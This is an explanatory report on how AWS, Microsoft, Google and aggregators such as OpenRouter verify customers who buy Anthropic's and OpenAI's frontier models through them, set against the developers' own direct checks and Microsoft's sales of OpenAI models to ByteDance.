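# Who verifies the customer when cloud platforms and aggregators resell frontier AI models

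## What does it mean to buy a frontier model through another company's platform?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. The companies that train these models, here called developers, mostly sell access to them rather than the models themselves. A customer's software sends text through an application programming interface (API), the model produces an answer on a remote server, and the customer pays according to usage.

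Customers often buy access to a frontier model through a company other than its developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to businesses through their cloud platforms, and they also offer account holders models that other companies trained. In June 2026 both Claude and the GPT models were on sale through the three companies' clouds, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. An aggregator such as OpenRouter instead forwards requests to many developers' models through one interface and sends one bill.

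These arrangements complicate customer verification, which means finding out who a customer is, who owns it, where it is and what it will use the model for. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC. A developer that sells directly can run its own checks. When a platform makes the sale, the platform has the account and payment history, and the developer may never deal with the customer directly, even though it has its own policies about whom it will serve.

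The best public figures on the size of this trade come from Anthropic, which filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing in 2026. Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds made up 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% (about $2.16 billion) in 2025, according to a Chinese financial news site's account of Reuters's reading of the confidential draft (龙, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*). McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, gives 48% for the part of 2026 that the public filing covers. The share has levelled off, but total revenue has kept growing. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If the 48% holds for those six months, about $7.8 billion of that came through the clouds. Revenue is only a rough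 guide to use because customers pay different prices, and one developer's figures can't represent the whole market.

The platforms have a financial interest in these sales. Reuters estimated, according to 龙, that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude revenue that passed through them in 2025.

### One request, four routes

Suppose a company wants Claude to summarise its supplier contracts. Its software will send the same text whether it buys access directly from Anthropic or through another company's platform, but different companies will handle the request.

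The simplest way to buy access is directly from the developer. The company opens an account with Anthropic and receives a key, a secret string that identifies the account. Its software attaches the key to each request. Anthropic checks the key, runs the model, returns the summary and charges the account, so one company, Anthropic, knows the customer, the payment details and the content of the request.

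Alternatively, the company can use Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers other companies' models. It needs an AWS account but not an Anthropic one, and it signs the request with its AWS credentials. AWS checks the credentials, runs Claude on servers it controls and adds the charge to the company's AWS bill. Anthropic's staff cannot access those servers, which Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* calls "zero operator access", and Bedrock's rules govern what happens to the data. A customer starts with a limit of 2 million input tokens (fragments of words) a minute and can ask for up to 5 million. Requests for a higher limit need additional approval from Anthropic.

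Google Cloud offers a comparable managed service. *Google Cloud expands Claude support on Agent Platform* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Google supplies the computing power and customers access Claude under the permissions and logging they already use for other Google services.

Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic released in May 2026 according to the software news site InfoQ (2026), has a similar name but a different structure. AWS handles sign-in and billing, and Anthropic runs the service. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the sign-up process. The company signs up in the AWS console, and AWS sets up a subscription in its online marketplace and redirects the browser to Anthropic's site. There the company enters its owner's email address and fills in a form with its name, type of entity, country and intended use. Completing the form creates a new Anthropic account, called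 an "organization". After that, an AWS gateway obtains a signed identity token for each request and forwards it to Anthropic, Anthropic runs the model, and AWS invoices the company every month.

Descriptions of who handles the data on this route changed during 2026. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, the data went outside the AWS boundary. AWS's June 2026 documentation described both companies as independent data processors. Anthropic now lists itself as the processor of prompts and answers and AWS as the processor of billing and identity data. It also commits to using AWS infrastructure for workspaces created on or after 18 September 2026, but may use other servers for older ones. Under all of these descriptions, Anthropic handles the prompts and answers, which are the data that matter for detecting misuse.

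The last route is through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, and it takes two forms. In the simpler form, the company buys credits from OpenRouter and sends its request there. OpenRouter passes the request on through its own shared access to Anthropic, Bedrock or Google Cloud, so the provider deals with OpenRouter's account. In the other form, called "bring your own key", the company gives OpenRouter credentials it obtained from the developer or a cloud, and OpenRouter sends the request through that account for a fee.

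A customer can use both forms at once. As of June 2026, OpenRouter's *BYOK* describes a default setting that retries a request through OpenRouter's shared access if it fails on the customer's own keys. If a customer has keys for Bedrock, Google and Anthropic, OpenRouter might try a request on all three of the customer's accounts, then on the same three services through its own. Unless the customer turns this fallback off, identical requests can therefore reach a developer under either the customer's account or OpenRouter's.

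| Route | Customer's account is with | Who bills | Who runs the servers | Who handles the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS and Anthropic | AWS, through its marketplace | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Aggregator, with credits | OpenRouter | OpenRouter | The developer or cloud that OpenRouter selects | OpenRouter in transit, then whoever runs the servers |
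| Aggregator, with customer's own key | OpenRouter, and the developer or cloud that issued the key | The issuer of the key for use; OpenRouter for its fee | The developer or cloud that issued the key | OpenRouter in transit, then whoever runs the servers |

The company that bills a customer is not always the one the customer contracts with. On Bedrock, the seller of record, or legal seller, varies by model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude and AWS as the seller of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic is also the seller in the marketplace listing for AWS's *Claude Platform*, which Anthropic runs.

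A Bedrock customer agrees to Anthropic's terms even if it has never opened an account with Anthropic. The version dated 18 August 2025, which AWS still had posted in June 2026, binds the customer to Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries and regions. The customer must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including to verify its identity and its use of the service, and Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking these rules. These terms give Anthropic a good deal of power on paper, but their usefulness depends on how much Anthropic knows about a customer whose account is with AWS.

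### What a check can establish

Verification covers four separate matters, and a customer can pass a check on one while the others remain unresolved. *Identity* is whether the applicant is the person or company it claims to be. A registration certificate may establish that without revealing *ownership*, and a genuine Irish company may belong entirely to a parent in a country the developer does not serve. *Location* is hard to confirm from a firm's registered address because its engineers may work elsewhere. *Purpose* is the hardest to verify because it concerns what the customer will do later and most of the evidence comes from the applicant.

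Anthropic's form for Claude Platform on AWS touches on three of the four, with fields for the organisation's name, country and intended use but none for its owners. Customers supply these details themselves, and submitting them is enough to create the account under the published procedure, though Anthropic may make further checks that it does not describe. Bedrock has its own sign-up form for Claude, which the next section examines.

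All of this happens at sign-up, before the customer sends any requests. Monitoring happens during use. Automatic filters scan requests and answers for signs of misuse, and in some arrangements staff then read what the filters have flagged, a step known as human review. If a thief steals a key from an honest company, even a sound sign-up check no longer helps, and only someone watching the traffic could notice the change. But monitoring also depends on knowing who the customer is, which may be the only way to tell a hospital's security team from an intruder when both ask for help with the same network code.

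The company that manages a customer's account is best placed to check who the customer is, and the company that runs the servers is best placed to monitor the requests. Anthropic does both jobs when a customer buys directly from it. On Bedrock, both fall most naturally to AWS, which did not train the model. On Claude Platform on AWS, the two companies each know part of the customer's information, and Anthropic has the text. Anthropic notes that each response there carries an AWS reference number and an Anthropic one, so an investigator could in principle match the two companies' records. The two jobs are most separated when a customer uses credits from an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which knows the customer while another company runs the model.

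Verification also determines who can use the most sensitive models. An access tier restricts a model, or its less restricted behaviour, to customers who meet set conditions. In late 2026, for example, Bedrock listed Claude Fable 5.1 as open to every customer and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having limited availability, with the note "verification required".

Developers also have a commercial reason to care who the customer is. A competitor can acquire some of a stronger model's abilities by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock forbid customers to train competing models this way or to resell without its approval. Individual requests may look ordinary, so the customer's identity and total volume of requests are better evidence of distillation than any single prompt.

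### The refused customer

A hypothetical firm applies to Anthropic for direct access. Anthropic cannot establish who controls the firm and turns it down. The firm then opens an AWS account and asks for Claude on Bedrock.

AWS now decides whether to accept the firm, using the information it has collected. Bedrock doesn't require an Anthropic account, so the new application isn't automatically checked against Anthropic's earlier refusal. That refusal would have an effect only if AWS asked about ownership itself, passed the firm's name to Anthropic, or received a list of refused applicants. The firm would still be accepting Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic could demand proof of identity or suspend it, but only after someone noticed that the firm was using its models.

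If the firm had chosen Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would have received the firm's name and country through the sign-up form and could have compared them with earlier records. Sign-up always creates a new organisation, so the match would be easy if the firm reused its name and much harder if it applied through a new subsidiary. If the firm had used OpenRouter's credits instead, Anthropic might have seen only OpenRouter's account.

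The second company could accept the firm without anyone having been careless. AWS might have ten years of invoices from the firm and a signed contract with its parent, and so know what Anthropic could not find out. In that case, Anthropic's refusal to sell directly was the mistake, and a shared list of refused applicants would have spread it to every platform.

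## Whose checks does an ordinary cloud customer pass?

When a customer buys a generally available model through a cloud platform, the platform runs most of the checks. The customer needs an account and a way to pay. Further requirements depend on the model and the cloud. Customers must fill in a short form to use Claude on one part of Amazon Bedrock and, at least in mid-2026, needed a particular type of contract to use it on Microsoft's cloud. Most GPT models had no published requirement beyond the cloud account. Model developers subject only some of their direct customers to stricter checks, which involve identity documents and business records.

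### Getting Claude on Amazon Bedrock

AWS's *Request access to models* sets out the procedure as of July 2026. The customer needs an AWS account with a valid payment method for AWS Marketplace, its online shop for other companies' products. Someone at the company also needs permission in the company's account to subscribe to Marketplace products. This internal control can stop a junior engineer from committing the company to a purchase, but AWS cannot use it to identify the company. Once an authorised person has enabled a model, other users in the account can call it without this permission.

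The customer doesn't then have to apply for each model. Bedrock makes its models available by default, and the first request to one starts a Marketplace subscription in the background. Setup can take up to 15 minutes, though requests may already succeed during that time. By sending the first request, the customer also accepts the model's licence. AWS advises companies that want to read the licence first to block the model with an internal policy until they agree to it.

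Claude has an additional step, the First Time Use form. AWS attributes this requirement to Anthropic and applies it to no other developer's models. The form has fields for:

- the company's name
- its website
- its industry, with space to enter one that isn't on the list
- whether the intended users are inside the company, outside it or both
- the planned use cases, in up to 8,192 characters.

An individual developer or student without a company website can give a personal portfolio, a project page or a GitHub profile instead.

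AWS grants access immediately after the customer successfully submits the form, so nobody has time to read the answers first, though AWS could still screen them automatically or review them later. The customer can fill in the form on the Bedrock website or send the answers from a script. AWS's *PutUseCaseForModelAccess* lists the possible results of a scripted submission. A successful one returns an empty reply. The errors specific to this call cover missing permissions, too many requests, a server fault and invalid input, none of which corresponds to a refusal because of the customer's stated purpose.

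In AWS GovCloud, a separate set of regions for US government work, an administrator enables each model by hand, and AWS tells customers that it grants or denies access to Claude based on their answers on the form. Bedrock can therefore make access depend on those answers, though the ordinary commercial procedure has no such step.

One form can also cover many accounts. Large companies often divide their AWS use among separate accounts, grouped under a management account. A form submitted from the management account covers the others, except in some regions that customers must enable separately, where they must submit it again. Suppose a retail group describes a customer-service chatbot on its form, and a year later its security subsidiary starts using Claude to look for flaws in network software. The subsidiary inherits the group's access even though the form describes only the chatbot.

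Customers can avoid the form by choosing a different endpoint, the address to which their software sends requests. Bedrock has two, `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`, and in July 2026 AWS exempted Claude on `bedrock-mantle` from the form. By November, Anthropic listed Claude Fable 5.1 and five other Claude models as open to all Bedrock customers on that endpoint. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 was available only on `bedrock-runtime`, where the form still applies if AWS has kept its July rule. A customer can therefore skip the form by using a slightly older model from the same AWS account. AWS gives no reason for the exemption, but a form that is this easy to avoid doesn't seem to be an essential safeguard.

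The published steps for OpenAI's models on Bedrock are shorter still. As of November 2026, AWS's document *GPT-5.5* lists the steps for a new customer as opening an AWS account, generating a key and sending a request. After sign-up, AWS may change an account's default usage limits because of its payment history or fraudulent use. OpenAI states in a guide from the same month that AWS manages access to the models.

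### What the answers can establish

The First Time Use form attaches a statement of purpose to a paying account, which is of some use to an investigator. If a customer said it would summarise invoices and then sends thousands of requests about breaking into computer networks, anyone with access to both records can see the mismatch. AWS could also compare the company's name with sanctions lists, or check that its website exists. AWS's instructions for customers don't say whether it does either, or who reads the answers.

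The form is much weaker as proof of identity. A fraudster could enter the name and website of a real logistics firm, choose "transportation" as its industry and describe a plausible use. The published procedure has no step that connects the applicant to the firm, such as a message to an email address at the firm's domain. The form has no fields for a registration number, a country, an owner or a named contact. Anthropic refused the hypothetical firm because it couldn't establish who controlled it, but the same firm could complete this form truthfully without disclosing its owners.

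A payment method provides somewhat better evidence because a bank has probably checked the holder of the card or account, though AWS receives only the payment details and not the bank's file on its customer. Payment checks, however, are meant to protect AWS from unpaid bills. For example, AWS's customer agreement, as of July 2026, allows it to bill an account more often if it reasonably suspects that the account is fraudulent or may not pay. This is little help against a well-funded competitor that wants to distil Claude and pays on time.

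These are minimum requirements, and AWS will know far more about its long-standing customers than the form contains. But a new account opened with a card can get the same generally available model, so access to Claude on Bedrock doesn't show how well AWS knows a customer.

### What the seller of record changes

On Bedrock, Anthropic sells Claude and AWS sells Qwen, but the seller of OpenAI's models depends on the model. In June 2026, AWS listed itself as the seller of OpenAI's models in its collection of licence terms, but it named only the gpt-oss models there. OpenAI has published the weights of these models, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone can download and run them. OpenAI sells its proprietary models itself. AWS Marketplace lists it as the seller in *OpenAI GPT-5.5 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, from June 2026, and *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, from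 November.

AWS also sells models from NVIDIA and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the ones on its June list were likewise available to download. A Bedrock customer refused one of these models would lose some convenience but could still download it. A refusal can limit access to proprietary models such as Claude and GPT-5.6, and those are the models whose developers have kept the role of seller.

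The seller of record determines which company the customer contracts with for the model. Under the Bedrock terms of August 2025, customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contract with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, and everyone else contracts with its American parent. This contract gives Anthropic the right to request proof of identity and to suspend customers. Anthropic can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits it from serving the customer. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must tell Anthropic promptly if it believes someone has broken into the account. If a third party sues Anthropic because the customer broke the usage policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment.

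A Qwen customer on Bedrock buys from AWS and accepts the model's public licence. It has no comparable agreement with Alibaba as the seller.

Although Anthropic is the seller, it doesn't get the customer's file, because the account is still with AWS. Even contacting a customer could be difficult, since Anthropic's terms provide for notices to go to "the address provided to Anthropic", but the First Time Use form has no field for an email or postal address. Anthropic may get contact details from AWS or ask AWS to forward a message. The terms for the French developer Mistral's models on Bedrock are more explicit about sharing customer information. They allow Mistral to receive a customer's account and usage information, but not its prompts or answers, for business analytics and support. Those purposes are narrower than verification, but the clause shows that a platform can pass on account information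 without sharing content.

It is less clear whether OpenAI can request proof of identity from customers who use its models on Bedrock. A customer that subscribes through AWS Marketplace accepts OpenAI's licence agreement, while OpenAI's guide says that "Amazon commercial terms apply to Bedrock usage." These terms are compatible if OpenAI's licence governs the model and Amazon's terms govern the service. But neither the Marketplace listing nor the guide sets out a right for OpenAI to request proof of identity. OpenAI and Anthropic are both sellers of record, but that alone does not show that they have the same powers.

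### Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud

Microsoft Foundry, the AI service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, has separate arrangements for OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. Microsoft holds the customer's account and sells OpenAI's models itself. Microsoft's *gpt-5.6-sol*, a catalogue entry from July 2026, advertises a purchase under a single licence with "no third-party dependencies".

In June 2026 Microsoft allowed all Azure customers to use the models it sells without registering, with two exceptions. Customers had to register for any model designated Limited Access, and they had to apply to switch off content filters, even partially, or to change the monitoring for abuse. Only customers that had a Microsoft account team or belonged to an eligible programme could apply for these changes. A customer that Microsoft knew little about could therefore use a standard model with its safeguards on, but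 could not apply to have them removed. Bedrock makes no such distinction in its form for Claude, which has the same fields for everyone and comes before any use of the model.

Registration used to be more common on Azure. A Microsoft list from July 2025 included Azure OpenAI among the services that required it, and in September 2025 Microsoft required it for GPT-5-codex, a programming model. Microsoft made the GPT-5.6 series generally available on 9 July 2026, but it first offered GPT-6 Astra, which followed on 3 September, through its Limited Access Program. Access to OpenAI's models on Azure therefore depends on the model and the date.

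The two clouds may also have set different conditions for the same model. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra as available on Bedrock in November 2026 and referred customers to AWS for access, without mentioning a limited programme. Microsoft may have opened the model to everyone by then, so the listing isn't firm evidence that the conditions differed. If they did, a customer without a place in Microsoft's programme could have bought the model from Amazon.

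To use Claude on Foundry, a customer subscribes through Azure's marketplace. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, as of November 2026, a customer making a first deployment reviews the terms, selects an industry and clicks to accept. This is less information than Bedrock's form collects, because the customer doesn't enter a website or describe its plans.

Microsoft has relied more on the type of account. In June 2026 it offered Claude only to customers with an Enterprise subscription or an MCA-E subscription (MCA-E is its customer agreement for enterprises). Other subscriptions had a default limit of zero requests a minute. It excluded student accounts, free trials, accounts that ran only on credits, and subscriptions bought through its Cloud Solution Provider programme, in which partner companies resell Azure. The customer's billing account also had to be in a country or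 region where Anthropic offered the models for purchase.

Some of these rules probably had commercial reasons. Microsoft's exclusion of enterprise accounts in South Korea, for example, is hard to explain as a precaution against misuse. But the rules also affected how much Microsoft knew about the customers it accepted. Microsoft did not offer Claude this way to an unknown customer with a new card, or to a company it knew only through a reseller. Microsoft also applied a version of Anthropic's location rule, through the billing requirement, before a customer could start. A billing address is limited evidence of location, but Bedrock's form doesn't collect one.

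The restriction to enterprise contracts may have ended since June. Claude on Foundry was still in preview then, and has since become generally available. Anthropic's November guide requires "an active Azure subscription" without specifying a type. If Microsoft has dropped the restriction, the remaining checks on Foundry's Claude customers may be little stronger than Bedrock's.

Foundry also divides the work differently from Bedrock. Microsoft says that Anthropic operates Claude there and is the processor of the customer's data. The customer has an account with Microsoft, and the published steps include no separate sign-up with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore handles the prompts, as it does on Claude Platform on AWS, but the customer provides much less information at sign-up than on that platform.

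For Google Cloud, the contracts are clearer than the sign-up checks. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* puts Google's AI service, then called Vertex AI, in the same category as Bedrock, with the cloud company hosting and managing the environment. In its March 2024 terms for Vertex AI, Anthropic (2024) made customers responsible for securing their Google accounts and promptly reporting unauthorised access. A Claude customer on Google Cloud therefore had an account with Google and terms with Anthropic, much as on Bedrock. Those terms are too old to show what Google requires from a new Claude customer in late 2026, and the contrast between Bedrock and Foundry is a reason not to infer Google's requirements from another platform's.

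### Buying directly from the developer

OpenAI and Anthropic can both run much stronger checks when they sell directly. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, as of November 2026, describes two such checks, one of which is business verification. For this, an organisation gives its legal name, its registered or operating address and information about its activities or intended use. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official business documents and evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for the organisation. It may compare these with official records and screen the applicant for compliance or other risks before approving the application, declining it or asking for more information.

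OpenAI verifies the identity of an individual, who needs an original government-issued identity document from a supported country or territory and may have to take a selfie to match the photograph. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for someone whose account OpenAI has closed to return under another company name, although they could recruit another person to pass the check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 as a condition for access to its advanced models and some additional features.

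Anthropic's process is similar. As of August 2026, according to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic requires individuals to show a physical identity document and, in some cases, take a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and stores the documents and photographs, and Anthropic can consult the records when it needs to, for example to consider an appeal.

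Neither developer runs these checks on every direct customer. OpenAI may require verification for certain products, features or models, and a customer that isn't approved can keep its existing access. Anthropic said in August that its checks applied to "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine checks on accounts. Earlier in the year, an Anthropic spokesperson said the identity requests concerned a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). An ordinary direct customer may therefore get an API key without showing a passport, and the developer may know no more about that customer than AWS knows about a new Bedrock customer.

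Selling directly lets the developer tighten its checks on existing customers. If Anthropic sees a suspicious pattern in a direct account, it can ask the account holder for identity documents and close the account if the response is unsatisfactory. On Bedrock, it can make a similar request under its terms, but the customer's account is with AWS.

Passing a direct check doesn't necessarily help a customer elsewhere either. OpenAI warns that approval for one product, organisation or "access path" may not activate another. Anthropic promises that identity data will stay with the customer, Anthropic and its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires disclosure. That promise is good for privacy, but taken literally it would prevent Anthropic from sending a customer's passport details to a cloud platform such as AWS to spare the customer a second check. It might still allow Anthropic to confirm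 that the customer had passed, which would reveal much less.

Ownership is the weakest part of the checks on every route. Neither developer lists owners' names among its published requirements, even though Anthropic excludes some companies because of who owns them. OpenAI might discover the owners from business documents or its risk screening. Anthropic could use a registration number to look them up, if the country's business register lists them. A Bedrock form with only a name and website gives an investigator less to start from.

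The table below covers generally available models and lists only published requirements, so it may omit checks that a company doesn't disclose. "Self-declared" means that the customer supplies the information and the published procedure has no step to confirm it.

| Route and date | Identity | Ownership | Location | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock, `bedrock-runtime` (July 2026) | AWS account and payment method; self-declared company name and website | None published | No field on the form; Anthropic's terms limit supported regions | Self-declared industry, users and use cases |
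| Claude on Bedrock, `bedrock-mantle` (July and November 2026) | AWS account and payment method | None published | Anthropic's terms limit supported regions | None published |
| GPT-5.5 on Bedrock (November 2026) | AWS account | None published | None published | None published |
| Claude Platform on AWS (late 2026) | AWS account; self-declared name and type of entity | None published | Self-declared country | Self-declared intended use |
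| OpenAI models on Foundry, standard access (June 2026) | Azure account | None published | None published | No registration form |
| Claude on Foundry (June 2026) | Paid Azure subscription of an enterprise type | None published | Billing account in a country or region where Anthropic sells | Not specified |
| Claude on Foundry (November 2026) | Active Azure subscription | None published | Not specified | Self-declared industry |
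| Claude on Google Cloud (late 2026) | Google Cloud account; other checks unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI direct, if it requires verification (November 2026) | Business records, identity document and possibly a selfie, depending on the check | No separate requirement; documents or screening may reveal it | Registered or operating address | Information about activities or intended use |
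| Anthropic direct, if it requires verification (August 2026) | Identity document and possibly a selfie; legal name and registration number for organisations | No separate requirement | Address for organisations | None published |

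## Who decides when platform and developer disagree about which customers to serve?

A customer can pass every identity check and still be one the developer would refuse. OpenAI would refuse ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, but Microsoft knows who ByteDance is and sells it OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft can do this because its partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own sales policy in China. Better verification would not resolve this disagreement about whom to serve. Anthropic's rules, by contrast, bind customers on other companies' clouds and exclude Chinese-controlled firms wherever they are based, but Anthropic has difficulty finding those firms.

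### OpenAI's models in China

The fullest account of Microsoft's sales is Ford and Hawkins's *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, published by Bloomberg in June 2026. It reported that ByteDance had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and largely used OpenAI's models. ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services together, so its bill for the models alone is presumably smaller. Three other large Chinese technology companies, Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent, also spent significant amounts on AI models through Azure. Bloomberg attributed all of this to unnamed sources, and Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment.

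Bloomberg has better evidence of how fast the business was growing. It reviewed a transcript of a July 2025 sales meeting at which Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told staff that Azure's AI revenue was rising faster in China than in any other sales territory. Azure's AI revenue in China had about tripled in the year to June 2025, after growing 400% the year before. That is roughly fifteenfold growth in two years, though Bloomberg doesn't give the starting figure. China is still a small part of Microsoft's business. Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress that China provided about 1.5% of its revenue in 2024.

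Microsoft has data centres near Beijing and Shanghai but does not run OpenAI's models there. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, its agreements with OpenAI rule this out because of fears that someone could steal the technology. Chinese customers reach the models over the internet from data centres in other countries, such as Singapore. Keeping the models outside China protects their weights from theft but does not prevent distillation, because customers still receive the models' answers. OpenAI has therefore obtained some limits on how Microsoft serves China, but the ones Bloomberg describes cover only where the servers are and leave the choice of customers to Microsoft.

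Microsoft sells AI models in China only to established companies, not to individual developers. An unnamed person who described this restriction to Bloomberg said it was in keeping with local regulations. Microsoft also uses automated monitoring to help stop customers from building competing products with the models. Other unnamed people told Bloomberg that it does not monitor Chinese customers any more closely than the rest.

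It is largely unknown what the Chinese companies do with the models. ByteDance, Meituan and Tencent did not answer Bloomberg's questions, though people familiar with their businesses said much of the spending supports their expansion outside China. Ant said it develops its own models and that its core products don't depend on anyone else's. All four companies train AI models, so each could in principle benefit from distillation. People familiar with discussions between OpenAI and Microsoft said OpenAI had at times complained privately to Microsoft that it was not doing enough to prevent Chinese companies from copying OpenAI's models. Bloomberg could not establish what changes, if any, OpenAI had asked for.

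### The talks of November 2026

Five months later, ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more on Azure, mainly for OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. The article cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the situation. Published summaries don't give the period the $500 million would cover, so it can't simply be added to the $1 billion a year that Bloomberg reported.

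Microsoft's talks with ByteDance angered OpenAI, according to the summary in ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies from using its models, but Microsoft does not apply the same restrictions. In the preceding months, OpenAI had again complained to Microsoft that Chinese firms were distilling its models. Bangura (2026) also reported, in *TikTok owner nears $500 million deal for Microsoft servers*, that OpenAI was concerned the deal could make distillation easier.

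Neither Bloomberg nor The Information has reported that ByteDance distilled OpenAI's models through Azure. ChinaTechNews.com states this about the November report. It also mentions an October report that two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, had trained new models on GPT-6 Astra, but does not connect either company to Azure.

OpenAI had previously suspended ByteDance's account to investigate a possible breach of its developer licence, according to a July 2024 news story copied on techyes.pages.dev. ByteDance told CNN at the time of the suspension that it had used the technology "to a very limited extent" in creating its own models. That admission helps explain OpenAI's suspicion, but it isn't evidence of what ByteDance was doing in 2026. The same story said ByteDance bought its access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, so it still had a supplier when OpenAI closed the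 account that OpenAI controlled.

On the day of the November report, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, said that Microsoft "should not sell AI tools to ByteDance." In that statement, from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), he objects that Microsoft holds important Pentagon contracts while supplying a company he accuses of working closely with the Chinese Communist Party, but he does not cite a law that the sale would break. The committee asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026), from 19 November, still described the two companies as in talks. No later report of a signed deal, or of what Microsoft told the committee, had surfaced by early December.

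### What the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement changed

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement twice in the eight months before Bloomberg's report. Both revisions gave OpenAI more freedom to work with other clouds, but as the companies and the press have described them, neither gave OpenAI a say over Microsoft's customers.

During the negotiations of 2025, Azure was the only cloud platform running OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted to offer them through Amazon and Google as well, and Microsoft resisted. The revised agreement that October gave OpenAI only part of what it wanted. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it bid for OpenAI's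 computing work before other clouds. But its access to OpenAI's technology remained exclusive until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined milestone that an independent panel would have to confirm.

In February 2026 Amazon and OpenAI announced that AWS would distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft and OpenAI responded in a joint statement that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). Azure also remained the only cloud that could provide OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without storing earlier ones. Most simple uses of a model work this way, so a business that wanted to send GPT a prompt through a cloud platform still had to use Azure.

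That exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026. Foley (2026) explains in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI may now offer all its services on any cloud, although new products normally go to Azure first. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 on a non-exclusive basis. Because of the amendment, customers can now buy OpenAI's proprietary models on Amazon Bedrock, with OpenAI as the seller.

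OpenAI can therefore try to negotiate customer rules with Amazon, or any other new platform, before it supplies its models. It cannot do this with Microsoft, which already has a licence for them. If OpenAI persuaded Amazon to refuse Chinese companies, they could still use Azure for as long as Microsoft kept its present policy. OpenAI has much more leverage over smaller resellers. It announced in October that services giving users direct access to its models would need its approval from 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

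The April amendment may also have made the disagreement worse. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue, although OpenAI must keep making capped payments to Microsoft through 2030. If no other payment replaced Microsoft's share, OpenAI earns nothing directly when ByteDance buys its models on Azure, but it still risks ByteDance using them to train a competitor.

Microsoft has its own reasons to worry about that risk, since it held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake then worth about $135 billion. A 0.4% fall in the value of such a stake would cost Microsoft more than all the revenue from a $500 million contract. But the stake may do little to restrain individual sales, because a sales team earns revenue now, while the damage from distillation would be gradual and hard to trace to one customer.

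### Microsoft's case and OpenAI's

Microsoft has not defended these sales in detail, so its case must be inferred mostly from reporting on its practice. None of the reports identifies a law against selling ByteDance access to a GPT model. The week of the November report, the US began requiring data-centre operators in countries including Singapore and Malaysia to obtain licences for advanced AI chips, but that rule, aimed at Chinese firms that rent such chips remotely, concerns hardware. Microsoft can also say that it operates in China to serve multinational customers and keep up with local innovation.

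Microsoft's buyers are also easy to identify. A supplier knows a company that spends $1 billion a year far better than it knows a new account with a payment card, and Microsoft has teams in Asia that manage ByteDance as a customer. If Microsoft found evidence of distillation, it would know whom to confront, and ByteDance would have a lot to lose. Refusing to sell to ByteDance might only move its demand somewhere less visible. ByteDance cannot buy Claude openly, but the Financial Times found in July that some of its engineers use it through personal subscriptions. Anthropic has to look for many separate accounts that seem to belong to individuals in other countries, while Microsoft has one large corporate customer to watch.

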